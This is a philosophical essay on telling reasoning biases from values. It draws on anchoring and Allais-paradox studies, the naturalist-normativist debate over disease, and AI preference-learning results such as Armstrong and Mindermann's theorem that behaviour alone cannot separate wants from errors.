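# Telling reasoning biases from values without assuming values: a test drawn from the debate over disorder

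## Biases, values and what a value-free test would be

Some patterns in people's choices are mistakes, which psychologists and economists call biases, and others express what people care about. Anyone who acts on another person's behalf has to tell the two apart. This includes doctors, financial advisers, trustees and, increasingly, AI systems that infer from people's behaviour what they want. The usual method is to choose a standard of good reasoning and count regular departures from it as biases. But such a standard is a claim about how people ought to reason, and it is an open question whether anyone can choose one without first judging what is worth wanting.

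Philosophers of medicine have argued over a closely related question since the 1970s. The question is whether facts about bodies and minds are enough to settle which conditions are disorders, or whether a judgement about what is bad for people is always needed too. Several of their proposed tests for disorder have counterparts for reasoning.

### Three cases

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a box of Belgian chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The bids could lead to real sales, under rules that made it best to bid honestly. Students whose digits fell in the lowest fifth bid an average of $9.55 for the chocolates and $16.09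 for the keyboard, while students in the highest fifth bid $20.64 and $55.64. Nearly everyone who hears of this result calls it an error, since the digits have nothing to do with chocolate or keyboards, and Ariely and colleagues describe such influences as "normatively irrelevant".

The general strength of the effect is less certain. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds that anchors (numbers that people consider just before making a judgement) have a large influence overall. But the influence shrinks or vanishes when the number is random or when participants have something at stake, and the chocolate experiment had both features. The case depends on how people classify the influence when it occurs, not on how large it is.

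People disagree about a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In a common version, a person first chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many who took the certain million now choose the chance of $5 million. The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option. These two choices together therefore violate independence, an axiom of expected utility theory which says that a component common to both options should make no difference to the choice.

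Researchers still disagree about whether people who choose this way have made a mistake. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, re-examined an experiment in which participants said which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, chose between lotteries, and could then revise any choice that conflicted with an axiom they had picked. Participants treated violations of some axioms as mistakes to correct, but there was no evidence that they did so for independence. Bayle and colleagues suspect that independence is hard to understand and that people may miss the conflict even when someone points it out, so the finding does not show that people knowingly stand by their choices. The famous pattern of choices is also fragile. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, drew on 81 experiments and found that it is more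 likely to appear when the payoffs are high and hypothetical.

Suppose a mother can reach only one of two sinking boats. Her daughter is in one and three strangers are in the other, and she goes to her daughter. Under a rule that counts every life equally, she chose wrongly, because going to the strangers would have saved two more lives. Most people would say that she acted out of love, and some would think less of her if she had stopped to count. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that morality and rationality sometimes require people to be biased, according to the book description carried by the bookseller Lehmanns.

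In each of these cases, one feature of the situation moves the choice in a predictable direction. People bid more when the digits are higher. Many people switch to the larger prize when the certainty is removed. The mother steers for the other boat when a stranger's daughter is in the first. These influences are not noise, which would push choices in either direction about equally often and cancel out over many trials. An observer with enough records could forecast each influence and estimate its strength. The mother's choice is at least as regular as the chocolate bid, so regularity cannot be what marks the bid as an error.

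Adding that people should treat like cases alike does not help much. As a critic of Kelly's book points out in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the real requirement is to treat *relevantly* similar cases in relevantly similar ways. The buyers' social security numbers are not a relevant difference between two boxes of chocolates. But the mother and a strict impartialist disagree about whether it is relevant that one of the two drowning girls is her daughter.

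### Bias, value and preference

A *bias* is a systematic departure of someone's judgement or choice from a standard it ought to meet. The dispute is over which standard that is. This definition is close to Kelly's account of bias in the pejorative sense, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kelly also allows a non-pejorative sense, in which a coin is biased because it departs from the pattern of a fair coin, but Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing this sense. Only the pejorative sense matters to someone who wants to help, because a departure that is not a fault gives nobody a reason to correct it. If the mother ought to save her daughter, her choice is partial but meets the standards it ought to meet, so she shows no bias in this sense.

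One complaint against Kelly's account is that it is too broad. Someone who always mispronounces the same word, or always makes the same slip in long division, departs systematically from a norm, yet few people would call that person biased. According to the critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly acknowledges the force of these examples and replies that he is offering a theoretically useful notion close to the everyday one. The critic thinks the notion strays too far from ordinary speech. This disagreement matters for a theory of the word "bias", but it makes little difference to a helper, who has as much reason to correct a repeated slip in long division as an inflated bid.

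A *value* is something a person cares about for its own sake, so a helper should serve it rather than correct it. A *preference* is only a ranking of one option above another. Economists often work with revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices. A student who will pay $20 for a box of chocolates but not $21 reveals a preference for the chocolates over $20. That preference may come from the pleasure of eating chocolate, from a false belief that the box holds two layers, or from anchoring on a pair of digits. Of these, only the pleasure is plausibly a value.

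*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the common practice in AI research of using preferences as a stand-in for values, arguing that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. The chocolate experiment fits this view fairly well. The students' bids were orderly (about 95% or more of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball), but Ariely and colleagues conclude that the students either had no definite price in mind for ordinary goods or could not retrieve one. On that reading, a student had a range of acceptable prices, and the digits determined which one the student bid. That bid then looked like a considered valuation. Even the clearest of the three cases is therefore a little less clear than it seems, since there may be no correct bid for a helper to restore.

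A helper can mistake a bias for a value or a value for a bias. If an assistant with authority to buy things for the student treats the $20 bid as a statement of what the chocolates are worth to him, it will overpay whenever somebody mentions a high number first, which sellers have good reason to do. If the operator of a rescue boat treats the mother's partiality as a distortion and sends the boat to the strangers on her behalf, the operator overrides what she cares about most. Many current methods for learning what people want tend to make the assistant's mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe methods that assume people make only random errors in pursuing what they want. Such methods will treat any systematic influence on a person's choices, including that of the digits, as something the person wants. A designer can add a list of known biases to the model, but this helps only with the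 biases on the list. The system can't work out the rest from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that quite different combinations of wants and errors can produce the same choices.

### The comparison with disorder

Doctors have to sort bodily and mental conditions in much the same way. Left-handedness is unusual and sometimes inconvenient, but hardly anyone now regards it as a defect. Grief hurts and can keep a person from working for weeks, but most people see it as the fitting response to a death. High blood pressure is common in later life and often produces no symptoms, but doctors still classify it as a disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* connects this classification with an "actuarial" model of disease, on which raised risk is enough even if no destructive process is apparent yet. We therefore can't tell a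 defect from a difference by how rare it is or how much suffering it causes, just as we can't tell a bias from a value by how regular it is.

Writers on disability ask whether a condition is a "bad difference" from the norm or a "mere difference", like variation in sexuality or race. The same terms can be applied to dispositions to choose. Nearly everyone considers the influence of the digits a bad difference. The pull of certainty might be either, and most people don't consider a mother's partiality a defect. In both medicine and the guidance of choice, someone with the power to change another person needs grounds for calling a trait a fault before changing it. The comparison has limits, most obviously that reasoning can be judged by standards, such as logic, that have no counterpart for blood pressure.

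Psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental illness until the 1970s, which shows the harm a wrong verdict can do. Activists attacked the diagnosis as moral disapproval presented as medicine, and the profession dropped it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides in the philosophical debate over disorder have since used the episode to support their position. *Normativists*, who hold that calling something a disorder always involves a value judgement, can take it as evidence that values were driving diagnosis all along. *Naturalists*, who hold that facts alone settle what is a disorder, reply that psychiatrists had failed to meet their own factual standard and returned to it when they corrected the mistake. So the fact that values influenced diagnosis does not settle whether they had to.

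The proposed tests of disorder fall into three broad families. The statistical test, best known from Christopher Boorse's biostatistical theory, counts a part of the body as diseased when it performs its function less efficiently than is typical for the person's species, sex and age. The functional test counts a condition as a disorder when some mechanism fails to do what natural selection preserved it for. Jerome Wakefield adds that the failure must also harm the person. The evaluative test counts a condition as a disorder at least partly because it is bad to have. Rachel Cooper's version also requires that the sufferer be unlucky and that medicine could in principle treat the condition. Thorell (2023), in *Health and Disease*, discusses Cooper's view alongside Boorse's and Wakefield's.

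### Where a value can enter a test

Values can enter a test at different points, so saying only that it "involves values" is too vague. Elselijn Kingma, in *Naturalism about Health and Disease* (2014), distinguishes four domains in which naturalists and normativists might disagree. One is the everyday use of the words "health" and "disease". Thorell notes that the two camps don't really disagree there, since both accept that ordinary talk and treatment decisions carry values. The other three are the theoretical concept itself, the way someone spells it out so that it yields verdicts, and the justification for spelling it out that way. With small adjustments, these three show where values can enter any test of bias: in its wording, in its application to a case, and in the choice of it over rival tests.

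A test might count a bid as biased if an irrelevant factor influenced it. This test assumes a value, because "irrelevant" means that the factor *ought* not to matter, and we can't learn that from any record of bids.

Suppose a test counts a bid as biased if it is far from what most buyers would offer for the same goods. The wording is not evaluative, but whoever applies the test has to decide how far counts as far. If the threshold is $2 above the average, the helper will pester many people whose bids are sensible, and if it is $15, the helper will miss a good deal of overpaying. Anyone who sets the threshold by weighing these harms is relying on a value to apply the test. Doctors face the same difficulty with blood pressure, which varies continuously, with no obvious gap between normal and dangerous readings.

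Suppose, though, that we could draw the line from facts alone. We would still need a reason to compare a buyer with other buyers, rather than compare her bid with the one she makes next week or the one she would make after an hour's thought. If we choose the comparison with other buyers because it protects people's savings, our choice of test depends on a value, even if every later step is pure measurement.

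A value in the wording makes each verdict partly evaluative. If a value enters only with the selection, the verdicts remain factual (this bid is $10 above the average), and the value bears instead on why anyone should act on them. Philosophers disagree about how much a value in the selection damages naturalism. *A naturalist response to Kingma's critique of naturalist accounts of disease* defends naturalism against the charge that values govern the choice among rival accounts of dysfunction. Thorell does not claim that the position she defends is value-free at the point of selection, but she still considers it closely related to naturalism.

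A *value-free test* is one whose wording, application and selection over rival tests all depend only on facts. The definition is strict because a helper who wants to sort other people's dispositions without taking sides on what is worth caring about gains little from a neutrally worded test if someone took sides in choosing it.

A test that fails this definition need not be subjective. Thorell sets out an argument by the philosopher Alex Broadbent that whether facts about health involve values is a separate question from whether they are objective, so all four combinations of answers are possible. Some writers have held that health involves values that exist independently of what anyone thinks, which makes it both value-laden and objective. Broadbent sketches a view on which health, like colour, depends partly on how people respond to the world but does not thereby involve a value judgement.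 Showing that a test of bias involves a value therefore does not show that its verdicts are matters of opinion.

Arbitrariness is a separate charge. A choice is arbitrary when no reason favours it over the alternatives. Which side of the road a country drives on may be arbitrary in this sense, and it expresses no value. A minimum age for buying alcohol reflects values, and legislators can give reasons for setting it near eighteen, though hardly for the exact birthday. The mother's attachment to her daughter depends on her own mind and is to that extent subjective, but it is not arbitrary.

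The standards also differ in kind. *Epistemic* standards govern belief and concern truth and evidence. *Prudential* standards concern a person's own good, and *moral* standards concern, among other things, what people owe to one another. Philosophers disagree even about the epistemic standards. People long ago believed on good evidence that the sun goes round the earth. Kelly counts them as biased because they departed from a norm of truth, whereas the critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews maintains that the norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence, which those people did. A test built on either norm might avoid moral and prudential judgements, but it would still need the normative claim that people ought to believe what is true, or what the evidence supports.

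The kind of standard also affects what a critic of a choice has to argue. If two digits lead a student to think the chocolates will give him $20 worth of pleasure, his belief may be ill-founded and he may overpay, so a critic can object on both epistemic and prudential grounds. The mother need not be mistaken about anything. She can know how many strangers are in the other boat and how likely each of them is to drown, and she may be right that losing her daughter would ruin her life. A critic who still says she chose wrongly has to appeal to a moral standard.

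## Why behaviour alone cannot tell a bias from a value

A helper cannot avoid choosing a standard of good reasoning by watching people for longer. Suppose a woman pays more for chocolate whenever she has just heard a high number. The number may have misled her, or it may have given her something she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour can settle which. They also showed that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when many fit the evidence, does not help here.

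### Policies, planners and rewards

In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a *policy*, π, is a complete list of what a person would do in every possible situation. A *reward function*, R, represents what she wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns those wants into actions by taking in a reward function and returning a policy. It contains all of her skill, along with her haste, forgetfulness and biases. A planner and a reward function together account for her behaviour when p(R) = π, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair *compatible* with her policy.

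They also give the observer the person's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that will never come up, whereas real observers see a few choices and have to guess the rest. Any remaining doubt about what she wants therefore can't come from a shortage of data.

One can define a planner that returns a person's actual policy no matter which reward function it receives. That planner makes every reward function compatible with everything she does, even one on which she wants above everything to be cold and hungry. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial, but it means that behaviour alone cannot rule out any account of what someone wants.

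This ignorance could leave the person much worse off. Drawing on a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm as regret, the gap between what she would have got from the best course of action and what she gets from the helper's. Whatever the helper does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes that gap at least half as large as the largest possible gap. This is a worst-case result. It gives no reason to think that this reward function describes what she wants, but observing her behaviour can't rule that out.

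Economists have long known a milder form of the problem, which arises even when people plan well. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring what people want from sequences of choices. They point out that a reward function always fits perfectly if it sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. But this reward combines what an action is worth now with the value of what it leads to later. For a man who never misses a dental appointment, the model assigns a high reward to sitting in the dentist's chair, so it would still predict that he goes even if a new pill prevented tooth decay.

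Experiments can solve the milder problem. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, after seeing it act in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. If the man stops going once he has the pill, the observer can infer that he never liked the chair. But this inference assumes that he plans well both before and after the pill arrives. An observer who knows nothing about his planner could equally suppose that he loves the chair and that the pill has made him forgetful. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every environment, because the policy includes what he would do in each.

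### Six explanations of an anchored bid

The anchored bids for chocolate show how easily such rival explanations arise. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) describes an auction, presented here with small round numbers. A woman bids on a bar of milk chocolate, which the seller calls "sweet", or a bar of dark chocolate, which the seller calls "sour". Under the auction's rules, her best bid is exactly what the bar is worth to her. Before each sale the seller mentions either a high number or a low one. For the milk chocolate she bids $9 after the high number and $7 after the low one. For the dark chocolate she bids $7 and $5.

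Two explanations fit her bids equally well. Most people would say that milk chocolate is worth $8 to her and dark chocolate $6, and that anchoring moves each bid by a dollar. The other explanation is that she values the chocolates the same way and isn't subject to anchoring, but likes naming prices close to numbers she has just heard, and likes it enough to move each bid by a dollar. In that case, her bids reflect an unusual preference rather than a mistake.

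She might even prefer dark chocolate. Suppose dark is worth $8 to her and milk $6, but the word "sweet" raises her bids by $2 and "sour" lowers them by $2. Then she bids $6 + $2 + $1 = $9 for milk chocolate after the high number and $8 − $2 − $1 = $5 for dark chocolate after the low one, and the other two bids also match. The words might be distorting her estimate of how much she will like the bar, or she might really enjoy chocolate more when someone calls it sweet, which Armstrong compares to a placebo that still partly works on a patient who knows what it is. Combining these possibilities gives six explanations of the same four bids.

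| Milk chocolate is worth | Dark chocolate is worth | The number moves bids by $1 through | The label moves bids by $2 through |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $6 | a bias | no effect |
| $8 | $6 | a taste for echoing numbers | no effect |
| $6 | $8 | a bias | a bias |
| $6 | $8 | a taste for echoing numbers | a bias |
| $6 | $8 | a bias | real enjoyment of the word |
| $6 | $8 | a taste for echoing numbers | real enjoyment of the word |

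These explanations matter to anyone who wants to do her a favour. A friend leaving an unmarked bar on her desk should choose milk chocolate if either of the top two rows is right, and dark chocolate otherwise. An assistant that bids for her should ignore the seller's number if it biases her, but ignoring it deprives her of a small pleasure if she likes echoing numbers.

In another experiment, she could choose which number the seller mentions. Someone who enjoys echoing numbers should ask for a low one, since she can then echo it and pay less. Someone who knows that numbers sway her might ask for the price she already meant to bid. If she asks for that price, it looks like good evidence of anchoring, but a defender of the eccentric explanation can add another taste, for stating her own valuation whenever anyone asks her for a number. Armstrong grants that this addition seems contrived, but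 argues that it seems so only because we already assume a lot about people, for instance that they want money, that they are fairly efficient at getting it, and that they either notice an anchor's influence or think the number doesn't matter.

An observer has the same freedom in explaining why the mother steers for her daughter's boat. The observer could credit her with love for her daughter and a sound planner, or with equal concern for all four people in the water and a planner that makes her rush towards familiar faces when she panics. Both explanations fit what she does, and if the observer adjusts the planner, both also fit whatever she would do in any other emergency.

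### Why simplicity does not exclude the absurd pairs

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually discard the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this habit doesn't rule out planners invented to make a silly reward function fit the behaviour, because some of the silliest pairs of planner and reward function are also among the simplest.

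They describe three such pairs. In the first, the woman at the auction wants nothing, because her reward is zero whatever happens, and her planner simply produces the bids she makes. In the second, she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner is greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Bidding $9 for milk chocolate after a high number is then exactly what she wants, and so is everything else she does, including the things she calls mistakes. In the third, she gets −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and her planner is anti-greedy, meaning that it always picks the action with the lowest reward, so she always does what she least wants.

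Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair yields the policy. Adding one short instruction to a program for the pair therefore gives a program for the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three absurd pairs can be built from the policy with a short instruction, such as "give 1 for whatever the policy does", so none of them is much more complex than the policy. If the shortest program for the woman's policy were a million bits long and each of these instructions a hundred, the shortest program for any compatible pair would be at least 999,900 bits long, and for any of the absurd pairs it would be at most 1,000,100.

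A second result applies to whichever planner and reward function you think truly describe the woman. If you reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse the signs back before planning, the new pair predicts the same behaviour, and the description grows by a few bits at most. Simplicity therefore gives an observer little or no reason to think that she likes chocolate rather than that she hates it and reliably acts against her own wishes.

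Both results are theorems, but they hold only for programming languages in which the extra instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes pages. The sensible pair would then be the simplest, but only because the inventor had built that answer into the language. The results also hold for some measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, although for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs this requires a planner that can read the program behind the reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the rewards alone, fails too, because the woman who wants nothing has the simplest possible rewards and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be.

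Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, which they support with informal arguments but have not proved. A sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in every situation for the particular person. It has to imply, for example, that anchoring moves bids for chocolate more than bids for wine, and by how much. People also disagree about which choices are errors. In a 1974 study, Slovic and Tversky found that people gave different answers about the rational choice in Allais's problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann take such variation as a sign that a sensible pair contains a lot of information that isn't in the behaviour.

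These arguments are suggestive but not strong. When people disagree about what is rational, some of them may be wrong, and the correct division between wants and errors could still be short to describe. Stronger arguments are hard to give because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to measure its complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann remark that such a definition would probably solve the whole problem. Whether or not the conjecture is true, an observer needs some reason other than simplicity to choose the sensible pair. If it is true, a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs, and if it is false, the sensible pair roughly ties with them.

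Armstrong and Mindermann call these other reasons *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about a person's wants or rationality that we cannot learn from observing her behaviour. Two examples from *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) are that people are at least weakly rational and that the effect of the number in a particular auction is a bias.

### Users who misperceive what they get

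Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, find that the problem persists even when they allow only one kind of flaw instead of any planner. This may be a fairer test, since real biases have definite forms. Their user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, like a diner trying the restaurants in a new town. The user learns sensibly from experience but may misperceive outcomes. An AI system sees the user's choices but not their outcomes.

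Suppose the distortion is fixed. A good outcome registers as good with probability u, and a bad outcome registers as good with probability v. If an option really succeeds with probability μ, the user experiences success at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal one time in five (μ = 0.2), and a diner recognises every good meal (u = 1) but mistakes half of the bad ones for good (v = 0.5). She experiences success at a rate of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Biechy and colleagues prove that she will act exactly like an unbiased diner for whom that restaurant serves a good meal three times in five, provided that the two start with the same expectations and learn by the same rule. Any sequence of choices is as likely from one diner as from the other, however long the system watches. No method that uses only their choices can therefore tell them apart better than chance, though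 an observer who could also see the meals could do so.

Confirmation bias is different because the distortion depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident users are that an option is good, the more often they register its failures as successes. They can therefore settle permanently on an inferior option. In one simulation with four options, users with this bias lost 17 times as much as unbiased users over 1,000 rounds.

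A system that can interfere with outcomes can expose this bias by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user switches to another option, while a user with confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing the same one. In the simulations, the system could tell the two types apart fairly reliably after 16 rounds if it also forced the user to keep picking the failing option, and after 27 if the user could choose freely. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures would be intolerable for a real person, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes.

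Forced failures don't expose every fixed distortion. If the distortion only turns good outcomes into bad ones (v = 0), both users register a failure as a failure, so the system learns nothing from causing one. It would learn something from the diner above, because she would register half of her forced bad meals as good. Biechy and colleagues have not worked out how clearly this would show in her choices.

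Biechy and colleagues define bias as a difference between an objective outcome and a perceived one, so any difference counts as an error. That is reasonable if a "good meal" is one that doesn't make the diner ill, but much less reasonable if it is one that she enjoys. A diner who likes half of the dishes that critics dislike has not misperceived anything. The mathematics is the same in both cases. The standard of error comes from the decision to call one of the quantities objective, which Biechy and colleagues make before the system observes anybody.

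Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the successful experiment. Forced failures distinguish a user with confirmation bias from an unbiased user who wants only good outcomes. But a diner who keeps going back to a failing restaurant might be loyal to the owner rather than biased. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only within the class of users they assume, and that people's choices may instead reflect habits or changing goals.

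### Models with an assumption built in

Researchers had tried to infer people's wants and biases together before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) warns that a program which treats every lapse as random noise will misread someone who smokes daily and wishes she could quit. Its model therefore includes particular lapses: agents can have false beliefs, and they can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Such an agent prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 on day 30. Some of the agents foresee their own changes of mind and others don't.

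In one test, an agent went out to eat three times. It ended up at a doughnut shop twice and once took a longer route to a vegetarian café, avoiding a second doughnut shop on the direct route. The program put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also judged that it preferred the café. A version of the program that did not allow for impatience inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts, the same result as simply counting visits.

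This improves on counting visits, but Evans and colleagues built in the assumption that impatience is a bias. They defined the agent's preference as what it would choose if delays made no difference, and treated the extra pull of a nearby doughnut as a distortion. Somebody who believes in living for the moment could run the same program on the same trips and conclude that the agent has a legitimate taste for nearby doughnuts. The comparison with human judges doesn't settle who is right, since it measures only whether the program agrees with common opinion. Evans and colleagues named finding another standard as a priority for later work.

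In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied a wider range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and the illusion of control. They produced each one by altering a term in the Bellman equation, the standard formula for planning ahead. They then gave a program a model of the agent's bias and measured how well it recovered the rewards, rather than having it infer both together. When the agent was biased but the program modelled it as rational apart from random noise, the program could do worse than if it had kept its initial guess without using the agent's behaviour at all.

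With the right model, however, a biased agent's behaviour often revealed more about what it wanted than a rational agent's did. In one driving example, a far-sighted driver does the same thing whether or not she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she cares about speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. Knowing someone's biases is therefore very useful to a helper, but the helper needs some way to learn them.

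Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulated agents because nobody has direct access to a real person's reward function. Biases may also affect what people say they want, and an experimenter who treated those answers as the truth would never find out if they were wrong about the biases.

More recent work also has to assume what people want in order to infer their biases or beliefs. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate which hazards a simulated driver tends to overlook. They set the rewards in advance: 100 points for reaching the goal, minus 100 for hitting a parked car, and minus 10 for hitting a traffic cone. When a driver crosses a patch of ice, the program can then attribute this to inattention, because the rewards include nothing for driving on ice. Similarly, Rawat and Rust describe a study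 that recovers what professional tennis players believe about where to aim their serves. The analysts could do this because they assumed that servers care only about winning the game.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) leave the rewards open and restrict the planner. In one of their models, they assume that a person who starts out making poor choices improves so that her average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her, but they prove that the observer can't in general learn how much better it is than the rest. A person with a bias that never fades, such as a settled confirmation bias, would not meet the assumption.

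### Does the missing information have to be a value?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour does not determine what a person wants. They describe this result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is, which would rule out a value-free test of bias. But behaviour is only a small part of what is the case, so the theorem does not rule out a test that uses other facts. Two clocks can show the same time all day although one runs on a spring and the other on a battery. To tell which is which, someone has to open the cases, and doing so involves no values.

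In the same way, an assumption that we can't infer from behaviour may still be an ordinary factual one. "The number she heard altered her estimate of how the chocolate would taste" is a claim about what happened in a woman's brain, and it is true or false whatever anyone thinks about how people should bid. "People generally want money" is a rough but well-supported generalisation. Even a full list of what someone wants only describes her, just as we can know that a burglar wants other people's jewellery without approving. A helper makes a value judgement when treating some of a person's wants as worth serving and some of her dispositions as faults.

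The word "normative" fits better given Armstrong and Mindermann's aim. They wanted the pair that matches human judgements about rationality, which concern how people ought to think. They also observe that people often agree about one another's mistakes, and infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from watching behaviour. That inference seems sound, but the shared assumptions could again be factual. People may assume, for instance, that other minds work much like their own, which is broadly true. Armstrong suggests that we read other people partly by projecting our own beliefs and preferences onto them. If so, we probably also project our opinions about which of our habits are faults, and those opinions are not purely factual.

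Observing how a person reasons internally could supply some of the information that behaviour leaves out. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one very unlikely hand would beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, even though the reward functions they imply are exact opposites in this situation.

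Suppose we can read the procedure in her brain. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is below a half. In either case, we would know what Alice wants.

But brain data don't show us directly what a quantity in the brain represents. Suppose we find one that depends on Bob's manner, and Alice calls when it is below a half. If it represents *her* chance of winning, she is in love. If it represents *Bob's* chance of winning, she wants the money and has taken his confidence for a bluff. The wiring is the same in both cases, so to decide between them we need to know what the quantity represents. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this as the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. It may well have a factual answer. We could check what the quantity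 tracks in other games, or ask what the mechanism evolved to do, although our goals differ from what evolution selects for. So brain data narrow the possibilities only with the help of a theory of representation, but that theory need not contain any values.

However, there may be no clean division between biases and values. Armstrong considers a pessimistic scenario in which the brain uses much of the same machinery for preferences, beliefs and biases. He notes that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust, and that anchoring has nearly the same formal structure as a taste. If this scenario is right, anyone who sorts the brain's activity into wants and errors is partly choosing where to draw the line, and will need a reason for that choice.

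In the formal model, speech is one more kind of behaviour. If the woman at the auction tells us that the number threw her off, a planner and reward function can account for her words as they account for her bids, perhaps with a reward for sounding sensible. A system could likewise treat everything that psychologists have written about bias as sounds that people tend to make. The woman's remark becomes evidence about her wants only if we assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind. These are factual assumptions too, and we can test them in part, for example by checking whether she avoids hearing numbers before the next auction. They are sometimes false, as when people deny that an anchor affected them.

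A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay proposes comparing what people do with what they approve of. The reader argues that a person's underlying wants should be the same in both cases, so any difference must come from bias. This comparison might reduce the number of assumptions a system needs, but it doesn't show whether the behaviour or the approval is biased. If a man watches game shows every night but approves only of documentaries, his viewing may reflect weak will, or his approval may reflect snobbery. Regret raises the same difficulty, since a person can regret a choice that was good for her.

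Suppose, finally, that all of these sources worked perfectly, and we knew exactly how the number affects the woman at the auction. We might discover that hearing a high number makes chocolate taste better to her without affecting her judgement. Her $9 bid would then be an accurate forecast of her pleasure. A helper would still have to decide whether to mention high numbers before she eats, or to shield her from them so that she stops paying extra for an effect that any seller can produce at will. People who agreed on every fact about her brain could still disagree about this, because some would count the added pleasure as a benefit like any other and some would call it a manipulation.

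## The statistical test: error as departure from the typical

An obvious way to judge the woman at the auction is to compare her with other buyers. If most of them ignore the numbers they hear and she doesn't, perhaps that difference makes her response a bias, and anyone could establish it by counting. Christopher Boorse based his biostatistical theory of disease on a similar comparison. He argued that doctors can call a condition a disease without first deciding whether it is bad, because they can compare how well a part of someone's body works with how well the same part works in similar people.

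### Boorse's theory of disease

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, Boorse (1977) defines health as normal functioning, "where the normality is statistical and the functions biological". The highest goals of organisms are survival and reproduction, and the function of a part is whatever it typically contributes to those goals. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps keep the organism alive, so that is its function.

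What is typical depends on the group. It is healthy for a baby to be unable to walk, but an adult who can't walk has something wrong. Boorse therefore compares each person with a *reference class*, which he describes as a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design. In practice this means people of the same sex and roughly the same age. A part is diseased when it performs its function much less efficiently than is typical in that class, and a cut-off sets how much less efficient it must be.

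Schwartz (2007), in *Defining Dysfunction*, gives the example of Mr. Smith, who is 70. After a heart attack, his heart pushed out about 50% of its blood with each contraction. The average is 60%, but doctors regard 50% as normal. A few years later the figure fell to 20%, fluid leaked into his lungs, and his doctors diagnosed heart failure. On Boorse's theory, they could make this diagnosis by comparing his heart with those of other men of 70.

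This procedure doesn't require anyone to approve of survival or reproduction. Boorse (1975), in *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, compares health with the mechanical condition of a 1965 Volkswagen. The car is in perfect condition if it matches the designer's specifications, whether or not the design is any good. A better carburettor may make it a better car without improving its condition in this sense. Species have no designer, so biologists work out the design by studying specimens. They do this for sharks and fruit flies as well, and can diagnose diseases in them without wanting them to live long.

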